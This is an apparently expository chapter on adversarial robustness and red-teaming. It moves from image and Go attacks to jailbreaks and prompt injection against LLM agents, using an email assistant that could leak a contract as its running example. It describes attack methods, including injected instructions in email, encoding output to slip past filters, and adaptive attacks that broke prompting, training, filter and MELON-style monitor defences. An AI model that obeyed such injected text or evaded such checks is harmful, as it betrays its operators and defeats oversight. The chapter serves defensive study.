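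The attacker's access has widened as well. An attacker who has a language model's weights can fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples) or prune it (remove parts of it) until it stops refusing. Researchers studying image classifiers never allowed this, because an attacker could trivially retrain a classifier to get everything wrong. With language models it can be a serious attack, because someone who wants dangerous information doesn't care if the altered model gets worse at everything else. It matters less for the email assistant, because the company's assistant would still run on the original model even if the outsider retrained a copy.

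Rando and colleagues also set out the opposing view that the field has simply moved from toy problems to real ones. Researchers could define a toy problem for text, such as jailbreaks that may only add a prefix of fixed length, but they have mostly preferred to study real attackers. Some also argue that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs, not answer every input correctly. But a model that avoids those outputs can still be misused, because a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions and assemble the answers.

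### Counting the inputs

It is tempting to think that text is harder because there is so much of it. The numbers don't support this.

A CIFAR-10 photograph measures 32 by 32 pixels, so it has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Under the 8/255 limit, each can change by any whole number from −8 to 8, which gives 17 options. The number of permitted versions of one photograph is therefore 17<sup>3072</sup>, or about 10<sup>3780</sup>. (It is somewhat lower if some numbers are too close to 0 or 255 to move the full distance.)

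Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>500</sup>, possible 100-token messages. A single tiny photograph has about 10<sup>3280</sup> times as many permitted versions. Messages would have to be about 756 tokens long for there to be as many possible messages as permitted versions of the photograph.

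Both sets are too large to test one item at a time, but images are easier to work with because the right answer stays the same across nearly the whole set. If the original shows a frog, so do almost all of its permitted versions. Pixel values also have an order, and raising one slightly usually changes the classifier's output slightly. An attacker can therefore calculate which way to move, and a mathematician can sometimes prove something about the entire range at once.

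In text, the size of an edit is a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed. "Please do not send the file" and "Please do now send the file" differ by one letter and mean opposite things, while two messages without a word in common can make the same request. Someone also has to decide what the assistant should do with each message, because there is no original message for which the right response is already known.

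### Replacing the missing limit

Researchers have tried to set a limit, specific to text, on what an attacker may change. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, divide a prompt into a concept, such as "tutorial on making a cake", and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker may change the query but not the concept. The concept therefore serves as something like an original input, because every permitted prompt must keep it.

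The division depends on the assumption that the concept alone determines which answers are possible. Su and colleagues argue that if changing a query alters the possible answers, part of the query belonged to the concept. This keeps the definition consistent, but testers must decide where the concept ends. The definition also doesn't cover an attacker who splits one request into several harmless-looking ones, because each has a different concept. For the email assistant, the concept might be "send the contract to this address" and the query everything else in the message. The definition would then cover any disguise for that request, but not an attack that first gets the assistant to copy the contract into a harmless-looking summary.

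Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, dispense with the original and limit a property of the text itself. Their attacker may send anything that looks enough like real writing. To measure this, they counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. If one token follows another once in every 50 times that the first appears, the pair scores 50. The perplexity of an eight-token stretch is the geometric mean of its seven scores:

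perplexity = (s<sub>1</sub> × s<sub>2</sub> × … × s<sub>7</sub>)<sup>1/7</sup>

The attacker must keep the perplexity of each eight-token stretch below 38,276, a limit that was set so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass. Anyone can use a table of counts to check whether a message passes and, if it fails, see which pair of tokens caused the failure.

The filter effectively stopped the two attacks that add strings of odd tokens to a request, as long as nobody adapted them. Boreiko and colleagues then rewrote the attacks to search only among substitutions that would pass the filter. Averaged over ten models, the stronger attack succeeded 89% of the time without the filter, and its adapted version succeeded 82% of the time with it. A tester who had tried only the original version would have judged the filter excellent. The adapted attack also did far better than PAIR, which uses a language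 model to write fluent text and succeeded 13% of the time with or without the filter.

The company would gain little from this limit. An instruction in plain English passes the filter easily, and the outsider doesn't need odd tokens if plain English works. The filter would also block five legitimate messages a day (0.1% of 5,000) if the company's mail resembled the ordinary text, and part numbers and tracking codes could raise that number. The limit is more useful in research, because it lets people compare different attacks under the same rules.

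### What Go programs show about a complete definition

The board game Go already has a perfect definition of its permitted inputs. On each turn a player places a stone on an empty point or passes, and the rules determine which moves are legal and who has won. The game has about 10<sup>172</sup> possible states, far fewer than the 10<sup>500</sup> messages above.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo by playing against it. The adversary made only legal moves. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo set to play well above the level of the best humans, although human amateurs could beat the adversary.

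The search first found that KataGo, when it chose moves without looking ahead, could be made to pass too early and lose on points. Finding this took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues blocked the attack with a rule about when KataGo may pass, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They ran the same kind of search again and found a very different attack, in which a new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

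That search used about 14% of KataGo's training compute, but the result was easy to reuse. A Go expert on the team learned the method by studying the adversary's games, then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. People had been playing against KataGo and analysing games with it since 2019, but as far as the team knew, nobody had exploited either weakness before.

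*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to fix the problem. KataGo's developer had already added positions from the ring attack to its training, and the original adversary's win rate had fallen to 0%. After further training, which used 8% as much compute as the defence, the adversary's win rate rose back to 92%. The team then put KataGo through nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. A new adversary using less than 5% of the defender's compute beat the final version in 81% of games, but in only 4% when KataGo searched further ahead. Finally, the team built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, and a retrained adversary beat it in 78% of games.

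These programs failed in a game where no one could dispute the permitted inputs, the goal or the test of success. A complete definition lets people agree on whether an attack was allowed and whether it worked, but they still have to find the attack. The company with the email assistant could specify exactly which messages an outsider can send without learning which of them would make the assistant release the file.

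### Limiting the attacker's effort

Tseng and colleagues needed to define robustness without relying on distance from an original. Under one of their definitions, a system is robust if training a successful adversary takes a lot of computing. Boreiko and colleagues likewise report how many arithmetic operations it took to produce each jailbreak. A threat model can also limit other kinds of effort, letting the attacker send any input but restricting the queries, money, expert time or access available for finding it. Each limit is an assumption about the people who might attack the email assistant.

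A limit on queries is realistic only if the company can count an attacker's attempts and stop them. The outsider can write from a new address each time, and a handful of attempts would be hard to spot among 5,000 messages a day. The outsider may also need only a few attempts on the company itself. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary against a copy of KataGo, and an outsider who can buy the same assistant can practise on it in private for as long as the budget lasts. The query limit is more realistic if the company's version differs from anything on sale, though some attacks may still carry over. The adversary trained only against KataGo also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, a different Go program.

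A budget is a sensible limit on the attacker when an attack would cost more than the file is worth. A rival bidding for a large contract might spend a good deal to see the company's prices. Someone who sends the same message to thousands of companies can spread the cost of writing it over all of them, so even a file of little value may be worth stealing. The company also has to compare the cost of the attack with the cost of other ways to get the file. If fooling the assistant takes weeks but an employee will give a password to a polite caller, the attacker will call the employee.

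A limit on expert hours assumes that the necessary skill stays rare. That assumption failed in Go, where other people used the ring attack against several leading programs after it became public. If a specialist needs two weeks to get a file out of the assistant, that estimate holds only until the specialist publishes the method, so the company should date the estimate.

Access is the easiest limit for the company to check, because it controls who has an account and which files the assistant can open. Whenever the company gives the assistant something new to read, it should recheck the assumption that the outsider can only send email.

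The order of moves also matters. Gilmer and colleagues note that a defender has a large advantage if the attacker has to move first, because the defender can then learn from the attacks. In Go, defending against any fixed attack took little effort. The company's filter is already running when the outsider starts writing, so the outsider moves second and can revise the message until it gets through.

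The company measured its 2% attack success rate under an effort limit of one attempt per message, with no rewriting. It has no measured rate for an outsider who exceeds that limit by spending a weekend testing attacks on a private copy of the assistant.

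## What can be proved about inputs nobody has tested

The company's testers tried 500 messages on the email assistant, but an outsider could send any of 10<sup>500</sup> messages of 100 tokens, and longer ones too. A certificate can cover untested inputs. It is a proof that no input within a stated set changes a system's output, or a proven bound on how often the system fails. Researchers can certify image classifiers against small changes to an image, and they have a few narrower guarantees for language models. They have also proved that some kinds of protection are impossible, but under assumptions that a real system may not meet.

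### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to turn an ordinary image classifier into one with a guarantee. Given a photograph of a cat, the new "smoothed" classifier makes many copies, adds fresh random noise to every pixel value in each, and runs the ordinary classifier on them. It returns the label that comes up most often.

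The noise follows a bell curve whose width, σ, the designer chooses. Let p<sub>A</sub> be the probability of the most common label and p<sub>B</sub> the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then gives the same label to every altered photograph within a straight-line distance R of the original:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>A</sub>) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>B</sub>))

The function Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.99) is 2.33, because 99% of the area under the curve lies to the left of 2.33. If σ = 0.25, p<sub>A</sub> = 0.99 and p<sub>B</sub> = 0.01, then R = 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 0.58.

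The distance of 0.58 is measured with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. On the 0-to-255 scale, an attacker within that distance could change one number by 148, or all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph by between 2 and 3 each. The usual limit of 8 per number allows a total distance of 1.74, so this certificate doesn't cover every attack within that limit.

The proof works because moving the photograph also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it, and the old and new clouds overlap. Cohen and his co-authors showed that, of all classifiers that label 99% of the old cloud "cat", the one that does worst on the new cloud has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. If the photograph moves a distance d, even that classifier labels a copy in the new cloud "cat" with probability Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>A</sub>) − d/σ). At d = 0.5 this is Φ(2.33 − 2), or about 63%, so "cat" still wins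 the vote. At d = 0.58 it falls to 50% and the guarantee ends.

This argument does not depend on how the ordinary classifier works, so the classifier can be a large neural network. This mattered in 2019 because no other certified defence had proved feasible on ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes.

Nobody can calculate p<sub>A</sub> exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and 100,000 more to find a cautious lower limit for its probability. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph and left at most a 0.1% chance that the stated radius was too large. They certified 500 photographs, with these results for the best noise level at each radius:

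| Certified radius | Correct label, certified to that radius | Correct label with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger radii but makes the photographs harder to recognise. The figures are from 2019, so they are a better guide to this trade-off than to what classifiers can achieve now.

A tested score, such as Bartoldson and colleagues' 74% on CIFAR-10, measures accuracy against particular attacks, so a better attack could lower it. With certification, even a new attack can't give a photograph a wrong label within its certified radius, apart from the small sampling error. The attack can still bring the vote so close to a tie that the program declines to answer.

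### Guarantees for language models

Gaussian noise suits pixel values but not words, because words are discrete and there is no value halfway between "now" and "not". Guarantees for text therefore need a different starting point.

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis, proves a bound for models whose output comes down to a decision, such as marking an answer "pass" or "fail". Call a decision fragile if some permitted small change to the input would alter it. R<sub>class</sub> is the share of inputs whose decisions are not fragile, and V is the share of attacks that produce an unwanted output. The bound is:

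V ≤ 1 − R<sub>class</sub>

An attack can turn an acceptable decision into an unwanted one only if the decision was fragile. Suppose that for 90% of answers, no change of three letters or fewer could alter the model's verdict. If the model makes no unwanted decisions on unaltered answers, attackers who may change up to three letters succeed at most 10% of the time. If it wrongly passes 2% of unaltered answers, the limit rises to 12%.

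The bound is harder to use than to prove, because someone has to establish that at least 90% of the decisions are not fragile, and testing can only find fragile ones. Even a test in which few attacks succeed therefore gives only an upper limit on R<sub>class</sub>, while the guarantee needs a lower limit.

The proof also applies only to attacks that stay within the permitted small changes. Maloyan states that this excludes prompt injections and jailbreaks. An outsider who writes a whole paragraph of instructions changes far more than three letters. For such attacks, the thesis offers a formula fitted to observed results, which Maloyan presents as a hypothesis, not a guarantee. The exclusion matters because injection attacks in the thesis's experiments succeeded up to 73.8% of the time against Gemma-3-4B, a small open model that was grading other models' answers.

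Another result in the thesis is more useful to the company. If the first part of a system turns several inputs into the same intermediate result, the system's final output is the same for all of them. Both parts must be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. If the company strips all fonts and colours from incoming mail before the model reads it, a sender's choice of fonts and colours provably cannot affect what the assistant does, though the sender's words still can.

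A certificate can also bound how often a model fails on a stated collection of inputs. The company could test a random sample of last year's mail and count the failures. A confidence interval would then bound the failure rate across all of last year's mail, including messages nobody tested. Cohen and colleagues used the same reasoning on their noisy photographs. The method works for any model, however complicated, but it doesn't cover an outsider who chooses a message deliberately. Even if the failure rate on last year's mail is very low, there may be a message that makes the model fail every time.

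### Adversarial inputs in high dimensions

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved that for some kinds of data every classifier has adversarial inputs close to almost all of its ordinary ones. The argument is geometric. On a globe, the southern half plus every point within 0.05 radians of it (about 320 km on the Earth) covers 52.5% of the surface. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, a half enlarged by the same angle covers more than 98% of the surface. If a classifier labels at most half of that sphere "cat", less than 2% of the sphere can be inside the "cat" region and more than 0.05 radians from its boundary, wherever the classifier draws that boundary.

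Images fill a cube and not a sphere, because each pixel value lies between 0 and 1, but a similar result holds there. Choose a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the cube, and draw a random image from that class. The classifier either mislabels this image or mislabels another one within straight-line distance ε of it, with probability at least:

1 − U × e<sup>−2πε²</sup> / (2πε)

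U is the class's highest density anywhere in the cube, and it equals 1 if the class is spread evenly over the cube. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is 99.97%. A distance of 1 is small in this cube, whose opposite corners are about 55 apart.

Real photographs aren't spread evenly, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. Suppose the images of a class were evenly spread except that 12 of the 3,072 values used only half their range. U would be 2<sup>12</sup>, or 4,096, and the formula would give a negative number at ε = 1, so it would guarantee nothing. A larger ε restores the guarantee, but a change that large may alter what the picture shows.

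Shafahi and colleagues also found that the number of dimensions is not the main problem. They enlarged pictures of handwritten digits to 3,136 values each, slightly more than a CIFAR-10 photograph has, and the photographs were still far easier to attack. They attributed this largely to the photographs' greater variety. The guarantee is also much weaker when the attacker's limit applies to the largest change in any single value, as 8/255 does.

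They concluded that the question in their title was ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how one measures a change. Nobody can calculate the limit for real photographs, because nobody knows their exact distribution. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) cites a later proof that adversarial inputs are avoidable in principle if each class occupies a small enough region. The theorem may also not apply to a classifier that answers "don't know" for most of the cube, although an attacker could then alter ordinary images so that the classifier answers "don't know".

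None of this transfers directly to the email assistant, because the theorem assumes a space in which an attacker can move a short distance in any direction, and emails don't form such a space.

### Bringing out behaviour that training made rare

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved a result about language models by treating a model as a mixture of two text generators, one well-behaved and one ill-behaved. Training makes the ill-behaved generator rare but does not remove it. When the model reads text that the ill-behaved generator would be more likely to produce, that generator's weight in the mixture increases, much as evidence shifts the odds between two explanations.

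Suppose the odds in favour of the ill-behaved generator start at one to a million, and each sentence of the attacker's text doubles them. After 20 sentences, the odds have been multiplied by 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, so they are about even. After ten more, they are about a thousand to one in favour of the unwanted behaviour.

The theorem gives a length at which a suitable prompt must exist. Let α be the starting weight of the ill-behaved generator, and let e<sup>β</sup> be the factor by which a typical sentence multiplies the odds. Behaviour has a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). A prompt can bring the model's average score to within ε of the ill-behaved generator's level once its length in sentences reaches:

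(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

If each sentence doubles the odds, β is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. With α at one in a million and ε at 0.01, the formula gives 29 sentences.

Because of the logarithm, if further training made the unwanted behaviour a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need only about ten more sentences. Generating 1,000 answers and keeping the best-behaved one would also force the attacker to add about ten sentences. A protective system prompt helps in proportion to its length. In a conversation, the model's refusals become part of the text it reads and count as evidence for good behaviour, so the attacker has to write more.

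The proof assumes that the unwanted behaviour keeps a nonzero probability, that the model accepts a long enough input, and that each new sentence adds evidence, whatever came before it. In the example, the twentieth sentence has to double the odds just as the first did, which may not happen if it only repeats the same point. The proof also assumes that the ill-behaved generator stays ill-behaved after any text.

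For the email assistant, the sentences would have to shift the odds when they arrive in a stranger's email. They might do so much less than assumed in the example if the model was trained to disregard instructions in email. The theorem wouldn't rule out a successful email, but that email might have to be longer than the assistant can read.

Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat, an open model from Meta. Nobody can extract the ill-behaved generator from a real model, so they trained a copy to display an unwanted trait and used its output as prompts for the original. The original's behaviour changed after about three sentences, and a standard protective prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. The experiments covered disagreeableness and attitudes to immigration. Developers probably train less hard against these faults than against, say, helping with weapons,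 so three sentences may not be typical.

In the experiments, a sentence shifted the odds more in the trained chat model than in the version before that training, with β about five times as large. Training may therefore make a behaviour rarer while making it easier to bring out with the right text, though Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture.

Su and colleagues, whose definition of a jailbreak keeps the concept of a request fixed, also conclude that training cannot prevent jailbreaks. They assume that harmful answers remain within the model's range after training and that the model still gives meaningful answers. Their argument would not apply to a model that answered every request with the same apology, but such a model would be of little use.

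### Filters that judge meaning

If the company can't make the model safe, it might filter the model's output. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examined filters that try to block text based on its meaning.

The first argument from Glukhov's team concerns models that write programs. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, implies that no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A filter therefore can't always recognise malicious software. The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, and the team acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real ones, but they point to virus detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice.

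Glukhov and his co-authors prove their main theorem for texts of limited length. A user can ask the model to encode its answer with a cipher, so that the filter receives only the encoded version. If the user can decode it, they get the forbidden content. The theorem therefore requires a filter to block the encoded version of anything it would block in plain text. But any harmless text could be a forbidden text in some code. Without information about which codes the user knows, a filter that blocks any text would have to block every text, so it can only block everything or allow everything.

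This proof holds only for a model that can apply any code without mistakes. It also includes some codes that would be useless to an attacker. For example, two people could agree that "See you on Tuesday" stands for a particular forbidden text, but they would already need to have that text. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a real attacker would usually need a general method, such as encryption, that works on text the attacker has never seen.

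General methods are enough to worry the company. An incoming email could contain an instruction for the assistant to encode a contract before sending it. A second model that checks outgoing mail for contract wording might then miss it. The company could block anything that doesn't look like ordinary prose, but Glukhov and colleagues warn that forbidden content can be rewritten to satisfy any such rule about form.

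*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that filtering prompts and filtering answers can both take too much computation to be practical, even when a suitable filter exists in principle. This result depends on standard cryptographic assumptions, which hold that certain problems, like breaking a good cipher, take too long for any practical computer to solve. The paper concludes that developers cannot get a safe system by attaching separate filters to a model they can't see inside.

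That result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't conflict with the company's own test, in which a filter on incoming mail cut successes to a tenth. The filter can be worth having even if no filter can stop every message.

### The model and the system around it

The theorems about language models concern the text a model produces, but the company loses a file only if that text also causes an action. Suppose an email makes the assistant issue a command to send a confidential contract. If an ordinary program holds every confidential attachment until an employee approves it, the command alone doesn't send the file.

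A programmer can prove things about that program because its rule doesn't depend on the wording of the email. But the proof covers only what the rule covers. A contract encoded in the body of a message would go straight out, because it isn't an attachment. A broader rule could hold every message to an outside address for approval once the assistant has opened a confidential file. The company could then prove that no such message leaves without approval, whatever the incoming mail contains, but not that employees will read what they approve.

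Glukhov and colleagues recommend access controls and user monitoring for much the same reason. They also describe limiting a model to outputs approved in advance, which makes it safer but less useful. For questions about deliveries, the company could let the assistant fill in one date in a fixed reply. A choice among 365 dates carries at most 8.5 bits, or roughly one character of text. Even if every theorem about the model's weaknesses is true, an attacker who controlled the assistant would need tens of thousands of these replies to extract a 30,000-character contract, or fewer if the assistant compressed it first.

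### Existence and ease of finding

A proof that a harmful input exists doesn't show that anyone can find it. People trust ciphers with 128-bit keys, even though a key that unlocks them exists, because someone trying a trillion keys a second would need about 10<sup>19</sup> years to try them all. Shafahi and colleagues likewise say that attacks with adversarial images might be impractical because finding the images takes too much computing.

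An attacker can usually learn more from a failed attack on a learned system than from a wrong cipher key, which reveals nothing about how close it was. For example, an outsider with a private copy of the email assistant might notice that one message gets a refusal, while another gets the assistant to open the file without sending it. The second message is then the better one to modify for the next attempt.

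A theorem's proof also affects how close it is to a usable attack. The geometric argument shows that adversarial images exist but gives no way to construct them. Wolf and colleagues do give a construction, and it worked with their stand-in for the ill-behaved generator. But they had the model's weights and could train a copy of it. An outsider without the weights of the company's model would have to use a different model, whose sentences might shift the odds much less.

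The cipher attack also requires the model to produce the forbidden content. Encoding hides an answer from a filter that checks the model's output, but it doesn't by itself overcome the model's training to refuse. An attacker may have to get past both the training and the filter with one message.

A proven minimum on the work needed to find a successful email would be a useful guarantee for the company, but none of these theorems provides one. For instance, a proof that the Go program KataGo had a weakness would not have shown how much computing was needed to find it.

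## Searching for attacks and deciding when to stop

The company has no proof of how hard it is to find an email that makes the assistant leak a confidential file, so it has to let people or programs search for one. This kind of authorised search is called red teaming. One successful email proves that the assistant can fail, but a search that finds none shows only that these searchers didn't find one with the methods and time they had.

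### How much a failed search counts

A failed search is still evidence, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to calculate its weight. Let q<sub>1</sub> be the probability that a search succeeds against an unsafe system, and q<sub>0</sub> the probability that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. If n independent searches all fail, the odds that the system is unsafe change by the factor:

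((1 − q<sub>1</sub>) / (1 − q<sub>0</sub>))<sup>n</sup>

Suppose the company thinks its assistant is equally likely to be weak or strong. It hires a red team that would get a file out of a weak assistant 90% of the time and out of a strong one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the factor is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, and the chance that the assistant is weak falls from 50% to 10%.

A team of beginners might succeed 5% of the time against the weak assistant and 1% against the strong one. If they fail, the chance that the assistant is weak falls only from 50% to 49%. A team with a higher success rate isn't always more informative. If the experts would beat the strong assistant 85% of the time and the weak one 90%, their failure lowers the chance only to 40%, because they would be unlikely to fail against either.

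Kaur also compares a search with a fixed list of prompts. Suppose an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, and a safer model does so for one in 2,000. The company would have to run about 4,400 prompts without getting a harmful answer to learn as much as it did from the first team's single failure.

Nobody knows q<sub>1</sub> and q<sub>0</sub> for a real red team, and Kaur's values are illustrations. The company could get a rough idea by planting weaknesses in copies of the assistant and counting how many the team finds, though planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones. The formula also requires independent searches. If the same team tries the same ideas three times, the second and third failures add little evidence.

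### Image defences that later attacks broke

Researchers who defended image classifiers often published their defences after their own searches turned up few attacks. Others then found more attacks by searching differently. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial images. In 2018, they and Anish Athalye showed that some defences had only obscured the gradients that attackers follow, so an attacker could still find adversarial images by replacing the usual gradient calculation. In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke more published defences, including some whose designers had tried to tailor attacks to them.

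An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defence under test, while a static attack comes from a fixed list and stays the same whatever the defence. An attacker can adapt a known attack instead of inventing a new one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke image defences that had appeared at top conferences.

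Nasr and colleagues argue that research on language models has neglected this lesson. Many developers test their defences on attack prompts that worked on earlier models, or run a general attack program without adapting it to the defence. The company's 500 messages were also a static attack, meaning that they were not adapted to the defence.

### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection.

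Their attacks all repeat one loop: propose some inputs, score the results, select the best and update the method. The team ran the loop in four ways:

- Gradient attacks use the model's weights to calculate which pieces of text to change. The team used this method against only one defence, because it is still unreliable on text.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding the attempts that score well.
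- Search attacks have a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, while another model comments on them and scores them.
- Human attackers write messages, watch what the system does and try again. More than 500 people took part in an online competition.

For each defence, the team chose the attack methods it thought most likely to work. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the success rates originally reported for the majority were near zero.

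| Kind of defence | How it is meant to work | Success of the automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Extra text reminds the model what to trust or what to refuse | 95% or more for all three |
| Training: Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Developers train the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering: Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | A separate model looks for attacks | 71% for PIGuard, about 90% or more for the others |
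| Secret checks: Data Sentinel, MELON | A hidden test shows whether the input has changed the model's behaviour | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

Knowing how the MELON defence works helped the attacker. MELON runs the model a second time on a harmless dummy task and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions again. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the model that wrote the attacks had no information about how MELON works, and 95% of the time when it had a description.

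The results closest to the company's problem come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does simulated office work and reads material that may contain an attacker's instructions. Spotlighting defends the agent by marking off the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching does so by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Static attacks on these defences succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time.

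Those are the most striking figures, and they depend on which model the defence protects. These are the results for two of the four models:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
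| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static attack failed every time against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A developer who added any of these defences to the model and ran only the static test could have reported a perfect score that was not due to the defence.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the defences based on prompting don't make a model more robust. The GPT-5 Mini results don't quite fit this conclusion, because Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. Some of this drop may be luck, since the team reports that results vary a good deal between runs. The team expects that a larger budget would bring high success rates against GPT-5 Mini, but it didn't test this.

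PIGuard stopped more attacks than most defences, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. An email assistant that fails at most of its work will probably leak fewer files too, so the company should measure both task completion and leaks.

### What the twelve results leave open

Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these numbers. They mostly followed each defence's original evaluation, so the tasks and definitions of success differ. For StruQ, an attack only had to make the model print a fixed phrase, whereas on AgentDojo it had to make an agent carry out an action, which is usually harder.

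They also deliberately gave the attacker a large computing budget, to find out whether each defence could be broken at all, not how hard it was to break. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a day on a cluster of graphics chips is enough to defeat it. That is a sensible standard for a safeguard that protects millions of users, but the company's outsider may not have a day on a cluster, or may not think one contract is worth the expense. The search attack rarely needed its full budget of 800 queries per scenario, though, and usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.

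The team left out designs in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted material. In most of the chosen scenarios, an attack on such an agent is bound to fail, because the attacker's text arrives too late to change the plan. Such designs suit only some tasks. The company's assistant could plan to look up one supplier's delivery date and reply to that supplier, but it couldn't plan ahead if an employee asked it to read the inbox and deal with whatever came up. The twelve results are evidence against defences that try to make a model recognise or resist bad text, but they don't show that every way of building an assistant fails.

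Carlini is an author of this paper and of the three earlier ones on image defences, possibly because breaking defences takes unusual skill. If so, the company should be cautious when a less experienced team reports that a filter withstood its attacks.

### People and programs as attackers

Against image classifiers, programs are much better attackers than people, because a person can't work out by hand which of the 3,072 numbers in a small image to change. Against language models, people were the better attackers, at least for a while. Rando and colleagues explain that many successful attacks use role-play, long conversations or social pressure, which are hard to express as a quantity for a program to maximise. One well-known gradient attack uses 500 steps of 512 queries each, 256,000 in total, to find about 20 tokens of gibberish.

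Competitions let many people with different ideas attack the same system. Nasr and colleagues held one with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, with extra money for the shortest successful message. The participants beat every challenge. An automatic check decided whether each attack had worked, and human judges handled appeals.

On 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attacked, the participants together succeeded in all 29 and the program in 69%. The comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them tried and the program had one run at each scenario. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them scored 75%, only about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. The results therefore support inviting many people more strongly than they support preferring a person to a program.

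The share of successful submissions in a competition can also mislead. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 9.3% without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8% with it. The people who took on the two challenges probably differed in skill or had learned from earlier attempts, since the filter is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack. Beginners and people who repeatedly submit the same text lower the share, even if one expert gets through every time.

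Programs can run through the night, and the company can rerun them after every update. These comparisons don't measure those advantages. *CART* (2026) describes a program for testing language models in which each result helps choose the next test. For every system that had a baseline, the program found more failures than replaying a fixed list of tests did, and the difference was largest for agents. Its findings don't estimate how often the systems fail in real use.

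It is unclear whether people are still better attackers than automated programs. Rando and colleagues wrote in 2026 that manual attacks beat automated ones, but the study they cite is from 2024. The program in the 29 scenarios used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, to write its attacks, and stronger models released since then may attack as well as people do. The company should assume that an outsider can use a capable model to write and revise messages, since its own testers can.

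The make-up of a human team also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the team's composition, its instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools among the factors that affect what a red team finds. If the company asks its testers to write convincing supplier emails, it will learn about those emails, but perhaps nobody will think to try an attack through a calendar invitation.

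### Effort as a measure

Two assistants can fail equally often overall but differ in how many strategies an attacker needs. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) measures this by trying attack strategies one after another and recording which one first succeeds for each goal. The result is a discovery curve, which shows the share of attack goals reached after one strategy, two strategies and so on. Suppose an attacker reaches eight of ten goals against each assistant by the tenth strategy. If the first two strategies reached seven goals against the first assistant but only one against the second, the second is harder to attack.

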